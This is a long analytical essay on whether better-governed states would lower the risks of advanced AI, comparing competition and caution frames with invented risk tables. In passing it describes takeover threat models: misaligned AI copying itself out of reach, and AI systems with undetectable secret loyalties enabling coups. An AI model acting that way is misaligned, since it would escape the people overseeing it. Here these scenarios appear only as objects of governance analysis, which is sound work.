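# Whether Better-Governed States Would Make Advanced AI Less Dangerous

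## The question and where it comes from

The safety of advanced artificial intelligence will depend partly on decisions governments make. One proposal for reducing the danger is therefore to improve governments, by changing whose interests they consider and by making them better at finding out the facts and acting on them. People who favour the proposal argue that this work helps no matter which country ends up with the most capable systems. Others who worry about the same dangers think it does too little or addresses the wrong problem, and some think it could do harm.

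Suppose a company is training a new AI system, and security officials in its country believe the system may escape its developers' control. A company in a rival country is training a similar system and shows no sign of stopping. The first country's government must decide whether to halt its own company's training or let it continue.

If the government cares mainly about staying ahead, it will probably let the run go on even after a grim assessment, because much of the possible harm would fall on foreigners and on people not yet born. A government that cares about all these people still has to judge how far behind the rival is. A six-week halt makes little difference if the gap is a year but may lose the lead if the gap is a month, so even a government with generous aims can choose badly if it misjudges the gap. It also has to be able to enforce its choice. In 2023 Rob Wiblin, who hosts the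 podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, put almost this case to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Wiblin said that if the US National Security Council concluded that a planned model might lead to human extinction, people were unsure which agency had the legal authority to stop it. Karnofsky answered that nobody was sure any agency had that authority.

Halting is not always right either, because a careless rival close behind might take the lead. Well-meaning governments also face *race pressure*, the incentive to accept more danger in order not to fall behind.

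Companies already face a smaller version of the choice. In November 2026 Anthropic, a leading US developer, disclosed that it had delayed training its next model (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the delay at least six weeks long, in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym 2026). Anthropic wanted the time mainly to secure the model against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well it pursues the aims its makers intend. Amodei added that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the national lead is in that range, a six-week government halt on all US companies would use up between an eighth and a quarter of it. A company that halts alone also falls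 behind its US competitors.

### The terms

A government's values, decision quality and power are separate properties. *Institutional values* are the aims a government acts on, especially whose interests it counts and how far ahead it looks. These can differ from its stated aims, as when a ministry praises safety but approves every risky training run. *Decision quality* is how well a government learns the facts, weighs them and chooses actions that serve its own aims. A dictatorship that plans and wins a war of conquest may therefore have high decision quality. *Power* is the money, force, authority and technology a government uses to carry out its choices. Legal authority to stop a training run is one example.

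In 2016, Open Philanthropy adopted the term *transformative AI* for AI that brings about a transition comparable to or greater than the agricultural or industrial revolution. A system that could do most scientific research unaided would probably qualify, but an excellent translation program would not. Muehlhauser reported in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. The definition is about how large the change is, not whether it is good.

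An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of what the future could hold. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever remove would count, even if everyone survived. *AI Governance*, by the political scientist Allan Dafoe (2020), cites estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI and 1 in 6 from all causes together. These are one person's considered judgements, and there is no record of past existential catastrophes to check them against.

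*Loss of control* means AI systems acting against the wishes of everyone in charge of them, so that all states lose. A system that copied itself out of reach and pursued its own objectives would be a disaster for both the United States and China. *Misuse of power* means people using AI to repress, conquer or seize a state, so that some gain while others lose. A ruling party, for example, might automate surveillance so thoroughly that no opposition could form. The difference matters because rival governments share an interest in preventing loss of control, but each may think only the other would misuse AI. Dafoe adds a third category, structural risk, for harms that are hard to blame on any one person or group. His example is the combustion engine, which led to urban sprawl, new forms of war and climate change, though no one chose that whole set of effects.

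### Why states matter when companies build the systems

Private companies train the most capable AI models, but one reason to start with governments when trying to make AI safer is their legal power. Anthropic argues in its policy priorities that only governments can make rules that legally bind a whole industry, or negotiate the international agreements and export controls that govern AI across borders. Anthropic supported transparency laws in 2025, and Amodei went further in an essay earlier in 2026, calling for regulation that goes beyond transparency and binds developers. In November, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of its builders and of "the societies that govern it".

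Karnofsky's reason has more to do with the companies' motives. In a July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he said he could see no way to a really low level of risk without government policy. He thinks too many of the players in the AI race do not believe in the risks, or do not mind them, and would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out. He therefore rejects the common description of the race as a trap in which every company would like to slow down but none dares to. If he is right, appeals to companies' shared interest will not be enough, and somebody has to make everyone comply with the same rules. Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, as he told his listeners, so he has a stake in the conclusion that one company's withdrawal would achieve little. The argument for compulsory rules does not depend on that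 conclusion.

States also matter because of where the technology first appears. The *leading state* is the one where companies or public agencies build or control the most capable AI when the decisive choices are made. Its government could decide whether to regulate a sudden flood of new inventions, whether to share them, and whether to use them against its rivals or its own citizens.

Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, warn that most institutions, including governments, cannot keep up with the pace of AI. That could be a reason to improve them or to work around them. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky pointed to campaigns for farm animals, where advocates got much further by pressing companies for cheap improvements than they expected to get through legislation, because every line of a law provokes a fight.

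### Where the idea comes from

The idea of reducing risks by improving governments in general grew up largely among effective altruists, who try to work out where money and effort do the most good. A profile by Jess Whittlestone, published by 80,000 Hours in 2017, ranked "improving institutional decision-making" among the most pressing problems to work on. She argued that better decisions in important institutions would help with almost every other problem. A Facebook group followed in 2018, and a first official meetup was held in London in 2019. A small volunteer working group grew out of these, and its founders, Moss, Clayton and Green, set out a definition and a plan of work for 2021.

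They define the field as improving "both the technical quality and EA alignment" of the biggest decisions made by the world's most important institutions. (EA is effective altruism, and "alignment" here means agreement with the movement's values, not the alignment of AI systems.) For technical quality, they borrow a six-part framework from decision analysts: framing the decision, defining goals and values, generating options, gathering information, reasoning soundly, and committing to action. Most of these parts are easy to identify in the training-run case. Officials who ask only "halt or continue?" may have framed the decision badly, since a joint halt with the rival could be another option. A halt that no agency enforces fails at the last step, committing to action.

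Under this definition, a government can improve by reasoning better in pursuit of its existing aims or by adopting different ones, and either can happen without the other. The second half of the definition assumes that effective altruists know which aims are better, and few governments or voters have agreed that they do. Moss and colleagues were also unsure how far the field extends. They define "key institutions" as centrally managed bodies that can direct outsized funds or set rules and norms affecting many people, but they left open whether legislatures qualify. This matters a lot for AI because in many countries binding rules have to pass through a legislature. A commenter on the post worried that the group had started from decision-making and then applied it to institutions, and that first asking what makes an institution good might have led to a different answer.

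Dafoe reached a similar view, starting from AI. He describes AI governance as the study of how humanity can best make the transition to a world with advanced AI, including which institutions would help people make the relevant decisions well. He thinks research is worth funding chiefly for the "assets" it gives later decision-makers, such as competent advisers they trust. He expects that any detailed plan for the international control of AI written many years ahead will almost certainly fail.

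Dafoe's historical case is the attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control in 1945 and 1946. The most serious plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, depended on the technical brilliance of people like Vannevar Bush and Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, nearly scuttled it, and Bernard Baruch, who took the American proposal to the United Nations, distorted it and argued for it poorly. Groves also persuaded US decision-makers that their nuclear monopoly would last a long time. He was wrong, and he could spread the error because he controlled the information about nuclear supplies. Dafoe takes the episode to show how much depends on individuals' beliefs and values. It shows that a government can badly misjudge its own lead when one official controls the information. It is weaker evidence that better officials would have achieved international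 control, since the outcome also depended on Stalin's government, and Dafoe lists many other factors.

### Competition and caution

Karnofsky (2021) states the idea most directly for AI in *How to make the best of the most important century?*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He contrasts two frames for the arrival of transformative AI. The "competition" frame focuses on which governments, companies and people make the key decisions. Someone who thinks this way may want to speed up AI development in less authoritarian countries, or in companies with wise management. The "caution" frame focuses on how the world makes the transition, with haste as one of the main things to avoid.

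Karnofsky ranks the possible transitions under the caution frame. The worst is misaligned AI, which pursues its own objectives and sidelines or destroys humanity. A scramble between states or coalitions that already have advanced AI is the next worst, and it might end in war or in permanent rule by one totalitarian regime. Negotiated limits would be better. The best outcome would be enough coordination for people to put off every irreversible step while they worked out what they wanted.

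The two frames often lead to opposite recommendations. A subsidy that helps one country's AI companies pull ahead counts as progress under the first frame but as a provocation under the second. The frames can also support the same action, as Karnofsky admits, because a country with a comfortable lead could use it to slow down and take care. How much weight each deserves depends heavily on how hard alignment is. If it is easy, whoever builds advanced AI first will probably be able to use it as they like, so it matters a great deal who that is. If it is very hard, a developer that rushes to finish first loses along with everybody else. In an informal survey Karnofsky cites, sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, estimates of the chance that alignment failures would drastically worsen the future ranged from below 5% to above 95%.

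He takes both frames seriously but fears people will overrate competition, because helping the good side beat the bad side is more exciting, and often more lucrative, than helping everyone avoid a shared accident. He also thinks people are too sure which side is good. When he asks which governments are least likely to use advanced technology to entrench one group's dominance, he says he does not feel great about any of them.

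He then suggests improving governments. In the Cold Takes post, he writes that helping "Country X" to get ahead could make things better or worse, but that it seems "robustly good" to work towards a Country X with more inclusive values and more thoughtful decision-makers. He gives the idea two sentences, under the heading "Helping governments and societies become, well, nicer", and offers no method and no evidence that the work succeeds. The idea is still attractive, because someone who cannot tell which frame is right, or which country will lead, would like to do something that is good in either case.

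### What Karnofsky would have governments do

Karnofsky was much less confident when he wrote about governments directly. In *How major governments can help with the most important century* (2023), he wrote that most of the ways they might get involved made him nervous. He thought nobody knew much about the situations that would matter most, and that governments are "stickier" than companies because they find it harder to drop a rule that has stopped making sense. He also thought governments were far too drawn to the competition frame and too little inclined to worry about a danger to everyone.

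His suggestions are therefore modest. He thinks governments should avoid premature action, including any push to make AI more capable. They should hire and train people who take the largest risks seriously and can balance caution against competition. Voters can help by not putting "terrible people in power". His main concrete proposal is better intelligence on other countries' AI capabilities, so that a government knows whether a rival is close to deploying something dangerous and doesn't start a race out of paranoia when no rival is. In the Cold Takes post, he also recommends that governments fund alignment research through existing science and defence agencies and help companies protect their systems from theft. By the time of his 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, he had become more supportive of requiring licences for very large training runs, with the option for regulators to add safety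 tests later. He still opposed giving governments broad powers to seize AI models.

Events in the United States in 2026 support part of Karnofsky's worry. President Trump rejected calls to slow AI development, and Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reports that he sees leadership in AI as a contest with China. In October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure that America "continues to lead the World", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). There is still some caution, since the force must also report on AI's risks and six companies have signed a voluntary accord on audits and outside evaluation. Karnofsky had mainly the United States in mind, and one administration's conduct cannot show that governments in general, including China's, tend to act the same way.

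He does not reject competition outright. In 2025 he told 80,000 Hours that keeping a US lead was a legitimate goal, partly because a country well ahead might find it easier to offer its rivals a deal on safety. But he did not favor the United States using its lead to "crush everyone" and impose its values.

### Four views

One view is that better values and decisions in government lower the risk whichever state leads in AI, so the work is worth doing before anyone knows which state that will be. Another is that it matters most which state leads. Amodei leaned toward this second view in January 2026, when SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that he saw no reason to give China's AI industry a boost during the critical period. Some critics object that making a badly motivated government more competent helps it do harm, so reformers must address its aims as well as its competence. Others support the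 aim of better government but expect general reform to have little effect because of rivalry and the short time available.

Much of the disagreement is about whether better governments handle dangerous technology better, whether outsiders can improve a government at all, and whether anyone could tell afterwards that the effort had done good. On the third question, Karnofsky's phrase "robustly good" is hard to reconcile with his later view. By 2025 he was telling 80,000 Hours that almost anything people do about AI could have unintended harmful effects.

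## Better government lowers the risk whichever state leads

In its strongest form, the argument behind Karnofsky's suggestion of improving "Country X" has five premises.

1. When transformative AI arrives, one state will lead, and its government's choices will make a large difference to the risk.
2. Nobody can say now, with much confidence, which state that will be.
3. The risk is lower if that government counts more people's interests, and if it is better at learning the facts and acting on them.
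4. People can improve governments in these ways in time, and can do so in every state with a real chance of leading.
5. The work does not raise the risk by some other route, for instance by speeding up a race.

If all five hold, the work lowers the risk and nobody has to guess the leader before starting. It would still lower the risk if everyone knew who was going to lead, but uncertainty gives the proposal an advantage over backing one side, where a wrong guess can waste the whole effort.

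### The total as a weighted sum

The premises fit into a short formula. Suppose there are n states that might lead:

R = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + … + pₙrₙ

R is the total risk, pᵢ is the chance that state i leads, and rᵢ is the risk if it does. The chances add up to one. Each rᵢ depends on that state's institutional values and decision quality and, according to the argument, falls when either improves. People can try to change the chances by helping one country's AI industry pull ahead, or the risks by improving governments.

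An example with two states and invented numbers shows how these efforts compare.

| What happens | Chance A leads | Chance B leads | Risk if A leads | Risk if B leads | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 70% | 30% | 10% | 20% | 13% |
| Both governments improve and both risks fall by a fifth | 70% | 30% | 8% | 16% | 10.4% |
| Only A improves | 70% | 30% | 8% | 20% | 11.6% |
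| Only B improves | 70% | 30% | 10% | 16% | 11.8% |
| Ten points of the chance of leading move from B to A | 80% | 20% | 10% | 20% | 12% |
| The same shift, but the contest adds two points to each risk | 80% | 20% | 12% | 22% | 14% |

The starting total is 0.7 × 10 plus 0.3 × 20, or 13%. When both risks fall by a fifth, the total also falls by a fifth, whatever each state's chance of leading. If B had a 70% chance of leading, for example, the total would fall from 17% to 13.6%. A reformer who improves both governments therefore knows the proportional gain without knowing which state will lead.

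The claim that better government lowers the risk whichever state leads holds fully only if the reform reaches every likely leader. If only A improves and B ends up leading, the reform achieves nothing in this example. Reforming A alone is still worth doing on average, but the benefit depends on A leading. The choice of which government to work on therefore depends on each state's chance of leading. Here A is the slightly better target, but B would be better if its chance were above one in three. A reformer who can influence only one government still needs to forecast which state will lead, which the argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

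Shifting ten percentage points of the chance of leading from B to A lowers the overall risk by one point, because B's risk is ten points higher than A's. Any contest that adds more than one point to both risks wipes out that gain. These results depend on the size of the gap, which is invented. If B's risk were 60%, the same shift would lower the overall risk by five points, as much as cutting both risks by a fifth. People who think it matters most which state leads generally believe the real gap is large.

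The formula treats the chances and the risks as separate, which may be wrong. A government that learns to make better decisions might also become more likely to lead. If reform cuts B's risk from 20% to 16% but raises its chance of leading from 30% to 50%, the total risk is back at 13%.

It also assumes that only one state's conduct matters in the end. Suppose both states build systems that could escape control, and a disaster from either would ruin everyone. If the two dangers are independent, the total risk is 1 − (0.9 × 0.8), or 28%. Improving A alone lowers it to 26.4%, and improving B alone lowers it to 24.4%. It then hardly matters who is ahead, and improving the more careless government reduces the risk more.

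### What a better government would do differently

Better governments could make the transition safer through at least six mechanisms. Each could sound convincing without operating in practice, so historical evidence is needed to test them.

The most basic task is noticing warnings. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) gives a British example: the National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, and any with an assessed likelihood below once in 100,000 years. Severe risks from advanced AI are new and very uncertain, so rules like these can easily exclude them, even though some forecasts put them well above the likelihood threshold. The paper proposes that governments focus less on ranking threats and work out what they must be able to do in a wide range of crises.

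Officials may also ignore a danger because they think someone else is dealing with it. In *Won’t the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, If Anyone Builds It recounts meetings with policymakers in Washington who thought the AI companies had their systems under control. It also reports frequent claims from people in the industry that regulation would fix the problem. These anecdotes come from people alarmed about AI, but if they are typical, each group is relying on the other.

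A warning is of little use unless someone acts on it. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes a field evaluation of a machine-learning system for catching bogus firms. The system correctly flagged fraudulent firms, and inspectors confirmed that they did not exist. But the tax department followed up late and inconsistently because it had no clear process for acting on the flags. A government with excellent tests for dangerous AI systems could likewise fail to act properly on the results.

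Much of what governments need here is therefore ordinary capacity. For catastrophic and existential risks, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) identifies the capacity to model risks, test systems adversarially, control deployment, verify compliance independently and share warnings across borders. These capacities do not determine whose interests a government will consider when tests reveal serious problems.

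Values matter more for the willingness to stop. In another invented case, a country that halts a training run would give up one unit of benefit and prevent ten units of expected harm, spread evenly over the world's people. If the country has a twentieth of the world's population and its government counts only harm to its own citizens, halting prevents half a unit of the harm it counts, so it continues. It would halt if it counted harm to everyone. Better information would not change the decision to continue, because the government is already right about what serves its aims.

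Self-interest may still be enough to make leaders slow down when the danger is great. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill discusses an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up AI research and capabilities rise very fast. He thinks most decision-makers, including the leaders of both the United States and China, would want to slow a very rapid one, because an economy that doubled every six months would be destabilising and people at the top have the most to lose from a new world order. Even without a treaty, a state well ahead could keep human decisions essential to the research. It could also choose not to pool its companies' computing power; he estimates that pooling would quickly triple the amount available for the largest training runs.

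A state without that lead needs an agreement, and rivals are unlikely to sign one with a government they expect to break it. MacAskill calls this a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains most in a single round by cheating, but both do better over time if they keep cooperating. The United States might pledge to limit how much new power generation it builds each year and keep to that limit, and China might then do the same. Each would probably catch the other cheating through spying and hacking, and could respond the following year. Power stations suit such a deal because they are visible. He is less hopeful about enforcing limits on software progress, which could greatly raise capabilities by itself.

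Decision quality helps with such a deal because a government has to detect real violations without reacting to false alarms. Values help because it has to keep its word even when breaking it looks advantageous. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) says international norms require a shared definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw lines, the technical means to monitor them, and the political means to punish anyone who crosses them. Even a very good government can meet only its own part of these requirements.

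Resisting misuse of power at home is different because the government itself may be the danger. MacAskill draws on an analysis of AI-enabled coups by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They fear that AI systems could be loyal to individual leaders instead of institutions, that they could have secret loyalties nobody can detect, and that a small group could get exclusive access to the capabilities a coup needs. Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who might refuse to help, but AI systems could replace them.

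Most of MacAskill's remedies aim to make refusal possible again. Developers could train AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, and could secure them so well that even senior executives have limited access. Armies could buy AI from several providers, with oversight from several branches of government. A state that already had strong courts and a legislature able to demand answers could adopt these measures more easily. A ruler who wanted a coup would block them, however competent the civil service was.

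Governments will also make mistakes about AI, so it matters a lot whether they can reverse them. Karnofsky worries that governments find it hard to drop outdated rules. MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions should lapse after a set period, such as 20 years, unless lawmakers renew them. They could also lapse after a certain amount of computation has taken place, which would make sense if AI made history move much faster. His example is Intelsat, the multilateral project that built the first global communications satellite network. It began under interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Negotiations for permanent agreements started five years later, and those came into force four years after that.

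The remaining mechanism is sharing the gains. If other countries expect to keep their sovereignty and get a decent share of the benefits from whoever builds advanced AI first, they have less reason to race. MacAskill thinks sharing would also serve the leading state, since having 80% of very large gains is much better than an 80% chance of having all of them and a 20% chance of having nothing.

A certain 80% share and an 80% chance of getting everything have the same average payoff, so his argument depends on each additional part of the share being worth less than the one before. Suppose the benefit to a state grows with the square root of its share. The certain 80% is then worth about 0.89 of what the whole would be worth, and the gamble is worth 0.80. A government that mainly wants its citizens to be rich and safe should take the deal. One that wants to dominate its rivals may not, because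 it cares about having more than they do, however much there is to share. Whether a government would share therefore depends partly on its values, and a rival has to be able to believe that it would.

### States that do not lead

Most countries have almost no chance of leading, so their own terms in the sum are close to zero, but they can still change the risk under the country that does lead. Suppose C, a third state with almost no chance of leading, makes equipment that A needs for its chips and demands safety inspections in return. If this lowers the risk under A from 10% to 9%, the total in the invented example falls by 0.7 percentage points.

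MacAskill names Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan as countries with this sort of leverage, because they hold essential or nearly essential parts of the supply chain for advanced chips. He expects chips to become the bottleneck early in an intelligence explosion, and chip factories and their machines take a long time to build. Democratic allies of the United States could strengthen their position by building data centres or making the most advanced chips themselves. He mentions that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC was already building factories in Germany and Japan, though not for the highest-end chips.

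According to *Diplomacy during AI takeoff*, an American ally might demand that the United States build values protecting the ally's sovereignty into its most advanced systems, with an agreed specification and inspections to check that it is followed. The ally might also ask for shared access to the systems. Such demands can work only while the leading state still needs something from its allies, so a country that notices the issue too late will have little to trade.

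Countries without chips have fewer options. *Two ways non-U.S. folks can contribute to AI going well* describes a wargame in which the team playing the European Union announced a treaty to halt the race to superintelligence, and the American and Chinese teams both signed. Its author had been sure the simulated world was doomed. The post concedes that wargames are not reality and that Brazil, for instance, cannot regulate the US AI industry. Players also face no voters, companies or generals, so the result at most suggests that such a proposal could be worth making.

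Some of these states are building the capacity to judge risks for themselves. Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to set up an AI Security Institute. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2026) describes this as a shift towards better government understanding of what frontier models can do. The new institute could help Germany decide what to ask of the leading state and check the answers it gets. It would also make it easier for one government to question a false alarm raised by another.

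### When no single government is to blame

The six mechanisms mostly concern how well a particular government makes a decision. Structural risk is harder to explain this way because no single actor is at fault.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that people who think only about accidents and misuse focus too much on the last step before the harm, asking how a better engineer or a better-motivated user would have behaved. The structural view starts from the assumption that in many situations changing one agent's behaviour would leave the risk basically unchanged. After an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set it off.

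Their account of a fatal 2018 crash involving one of Uber's self-driving cars shows the difference. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. More skilled engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure.

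Governments can face this pressure too. Many scholars argue that European railways contributed to the First World War because interlocking timetables forced states into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, though historians still debate how much this mattered. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give a modern parallel in which AI makes it easier to track another country's missiles and submarines. A state that fears losing the ability to strike back may then escalate early in a crisis, even if it only wants to defend itself. This could happen without anyone misusing AI or any AI system malfunctioning.

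Inside a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can change everyone's incentives at once by setting rules and assigning liability. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say the biggest obstacle in practice tends to be regulators' lack of resources and competence, which better government could fix directly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says institutions learned to manage hazards in aviation, nuclear energy and medicine, but may adapt too slowly to AI if its capabilities grow faster than the means of controlling them.

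Between countries, however, structural risk weakens the argument for improving one government at a time. No higher authority sets the rules, and competent governments also face pressure to race. Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, said he thought the United States would build autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and their machines gave them an operational advantage. Better officials in Washington would not by themselves remove that reason to build the weapons. The optimistic argument is strongest here if reform reaches several governments together or helps them build shared institutions.

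In a later essay, Dafoe ties the importance of existing institutions to what kind of technology AI turns out to be. On what he calls the superintelligence perspective, one or a few systems surpass everyone else, perhaps soon and after rapid self-improvement. It then makes sense to concentrate on the culture and safety expertise of the groups most likely to build them. On the ecology perspective, many different AI systems interact around the world. On the general-purpose-technology perspective, AI resembles electricity or steam power, and the danger comes from how it changes war, work and political control. He thinks existing social systems are more likely to be critical to the outcome under the last two perspectives.

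People who expect slow, widespread change therefore have more reason to improve governments than people who expect one laboratory to produce a superintelligence next year. Dafoe does not ask anyone to choose a single perspective, and the general-purpose view could help someone anticipate the political conditions under which a superintelligence would appear.

He also uses the idea of an existential risk factor, something that raises the risk indirectly. He notes that policies that reduce smoking can do more against cancer than investment in chemotherapy. Poor government could be a similar risk factor. He worries that polarised democracies may lose the ability to deliberate competently, which would lower the chance that they shape advanced AI well. The comparison with smoking shows only that indirect causes can matter a lot. Nobody has measured the effect of bad government on existential risk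 the way doctors can measure the effect of smoking on cancer rates.

### Preparing for decisions nobody can foresee

If nobody knows which state will lead or what the crisis will look like, it is hard to say in advance what a good decision would be. Dafoe addresses this with what he calls the asset-decision model of research. Researchers first produce assets, which people such as heads of state, generals, diplomats and company executives then use to make important decisions well. The assets can be technical solutions or strategic insights, but also a shared perception of the risks, a more cooperative outlook, and advisers who have credibility and connections.

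He contrasts this with a narrower "product model", which values research for the written answers it gives to specific questions. That model suits vaccine research during a pandemic, when everyone knows what the product should be. He guesses that in AI governance about 80% of the value comes from other things, such as training people and giving them authority. He led a research centre that did this kind of work, but his nuclear example gives the estimate some support. H.G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and so helped the physicist Leo Szilard foresee the need for global control, but the later negotiations depended on details that no one could have planned for decades earlier.

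Assets differ in how many states can use them. A method for verifying that a data centre is obeying a treaty would be useful to both Washington and Beijing. An adviser whom the American president trusts is useful only in Washington, and perhaps only under that president. Since Dafoe gives great weight to trusted access to people "in the room", some of the most valuable assets would improve government in only one of the states that might lead. To help whichever state leads, a programme would need to have advisers in several capitals or concentrate on knowledge that any state can use.

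Lawyers have developed a version of the same idea for governments themselves. LawAI's *Radical Optionality* (2026) introduces an essay by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock on how governments should act when they don't know what transformative AI will require. Bullock (2026) summarises the advice as avoiding overregulation in the short term while building the capacity to regulate extremely advanced systems competently if they arrive. In a passage quoted in Jack Clark's newsletter, *Import AI 456* (2026), the essay describes the aim as "preserving democratic governments' ability to make good decisions". Governments would build institutions, information channels and legal authority before they needed them.

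This fits the training-run case well, since a government that discovers during an emergency that no agency can order a halt has discovered it too late. But the essay is about democratic governments, and the argument about whichever state leads has to cover undemocratic ones too. Legal powers that a democracy holds in reserve are fairly safe as long as courts and elections can restrain their use. In a state without those restraints, the same powers would mainly make its rulers more powerful.

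### MacAskill on better decisions and better decision-makers

MacAskill is interested both in avoiding catastrophe and in futures that go very well. He proposes changes to how groups decide and to who decides. He warns that he has not examined his proposals deeply and expects many to be misguided or even harmful.

He complains that most democracies choose badly between few options. Under plurality voting, each voter names one candidate, which conveys very little about what the voter wants. Decades of research have produced alternatives such as approval voting, which lets people vote for every candidate they find acceptable, and the Schulze method, which uses voters' full rankings to compare candidates in pairs. Deliberative assemblies, with members chosen by lot, could give citizens time to study a question before deciding it. As far as he knows, no major institution has adopted what this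 research recommends to any significant degree.

He argues that a new voting procedure changes the balance of power, so the people who won under the old one have reason to resist it. This makes it harder to reform voting before transformative AI arrives. He is more hopeful about institutions that don't exist yet, whose designers could use realistic simulations to test different procedures first. AI could also help voters understand the issues and express more detailed preferences. Governments could use AI advisers too, though he expects governments to lag in adopting them because of privacy concerns, procurement rules or unfamiliarity.

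He also wants to empower responsible actors. The people in charge during an intelligence explosion should be cooperative, thoughtful, humble and competent, and should act for everyone's benefit rather than seek power for themselves. Voters can influence who these people are, as can journalists who expose bad conduct, investors who choose which companies to fund, and AI researchers who choose where to work. The researchers have reason to use their influence early, because they will lose most of it once AI automates their jobs.

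Part of his case is mathematical. Suppose the value of the future is the product of how well people handle several challenges, so that failing one spoils the rest. In an invented example, there are two challenges, each with a 50% chance of going well. If the results are independent, both go well 25% of the time. If the same people decide both, and get either everything right or everything wrong, both go well 50% of the time. Even a 40% chance of those people getting everything right would be better than 25%. Good decision-makers are therefore especially valuable when they influence many issues at once.

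The same calculation makes concentrated power look attractive, but MacAskill gives several reasons for caution. Trying to get a bigger share for your own values is less cooperative than trying to make everyone better off, and other people will resist it. Those who gain power may not behave as nobly as they expected, and may be wrong about who is responsible. He would rather that people with a variety of moral views keep some power and argue or bargain with one another. He also warns that if a single country or company had superintelligence and faced few checks, a worldwide autocracy would be much more likely.

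"Empowering responsible actors" covers policies with very different bearings on the question of who leads. Hiring thoughtful officials in both Washington and Beijing would lower the risk whichever country leads. Helping the country one considers more responsible to win changes each country's chance of leading, so it fits the rival view that it matters most which state leads.

### Governments that are too weak or too strong

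Bullock and colleagues borrow an idea from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who hold that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" where the state and society are in balance. Their argument is therefore not a case for stronger states. The corridor lies between the absent Leviathan, a state too weak to keep order or protect rights, and the despotic Leviathan, a state so strong that it suppresses society. It is narrow because officials and citizens keep trying to increase their own power, and new technology can shift the balance suddenly.

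They argue that artificial general intelligence, which they define as systems at least as good as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of cognitive tasks, could make a state too weak or too powerful. If powerful systems spread faster among private groups than through government, the state may lose its ability to tax, regulate and protect elections. If the state adopts them faster, it could watch everyone and enforce every rule.

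Perfect enforcement of existing rules can be harmful. In 2022 the American road-safety regulator had Tesla recall a feature that let its cars roll slowly through stop signs. Human drivers regularly do this at empty junctions, and police officers can decide whether to penalize them. Software made every instance visible, and the regulator demanded a level of compliance that would seem draconian if applied to people. With cheap automated monitoring, a government could enforce every law this strictly against its citizens.

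Bullock and colleagues recommend keeping human judgement and accountability alongside AI in public agencies, protecting privacy with technology that limits what the state can see, and giving citizens better ways to influence decisions. They also want governments to rehearse for failures. Their argument is conceptual, and they do not measure how close any country is to either edge.

Their framework shows why power has to be treated separately from values and decision quality. Suppose the 10% risk under state A consists of six percentage points from loss of control and four from misuse of power. A new authority to inspect and halt any training run might cut the risk from loss of control to four points. If the same authority lets the president's allies take over the leading laboratory, the risk from misuse might rise to seven points, bringing the total to 11%. A court that could review each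 order might prevent most of the increase in misuse risk, provided the president obeyed it.

In both the United States and China, a stronger state is safer only if it can use its new power against a dangerous AI project and someone can stop it from using that power against its own people. China's one-party system gives outsiders less reason to expect that anyone could stop such abuse. American institutions offer more ways to resist it, but they would have to keep working while AI systems replaced many of the officials and soldiers whose cooperation a president now needs.

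## It matters most which state leads

Some people think the difference between the American and Chinese systems of government matters more than anything reformers could achieve inside either one. Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, have both made this case at length. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, Amodei puts the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) first among those he fears could use AI to seize power or make their rule permanent. Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper published that May, describes how the United States and its allies could stay ahead.

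Both have in mind what Amodei calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He means millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported his "strong belief" that the world will face this within a year or two. In the essay he is less certain, giving that timeline a decent chance and arrival within the next few years a very strong one.

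### Why the lead might matter so much

Amodei's first concern, which also underlies fears of AI-enabled coups, is that rulers would no longer need soldiers and officials who might refuse their orders. A government could use software to read every message in the country, list everyone who disagrees with it, and send drones to follow them. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications to repress people on a scale that human officials could not manage alone.

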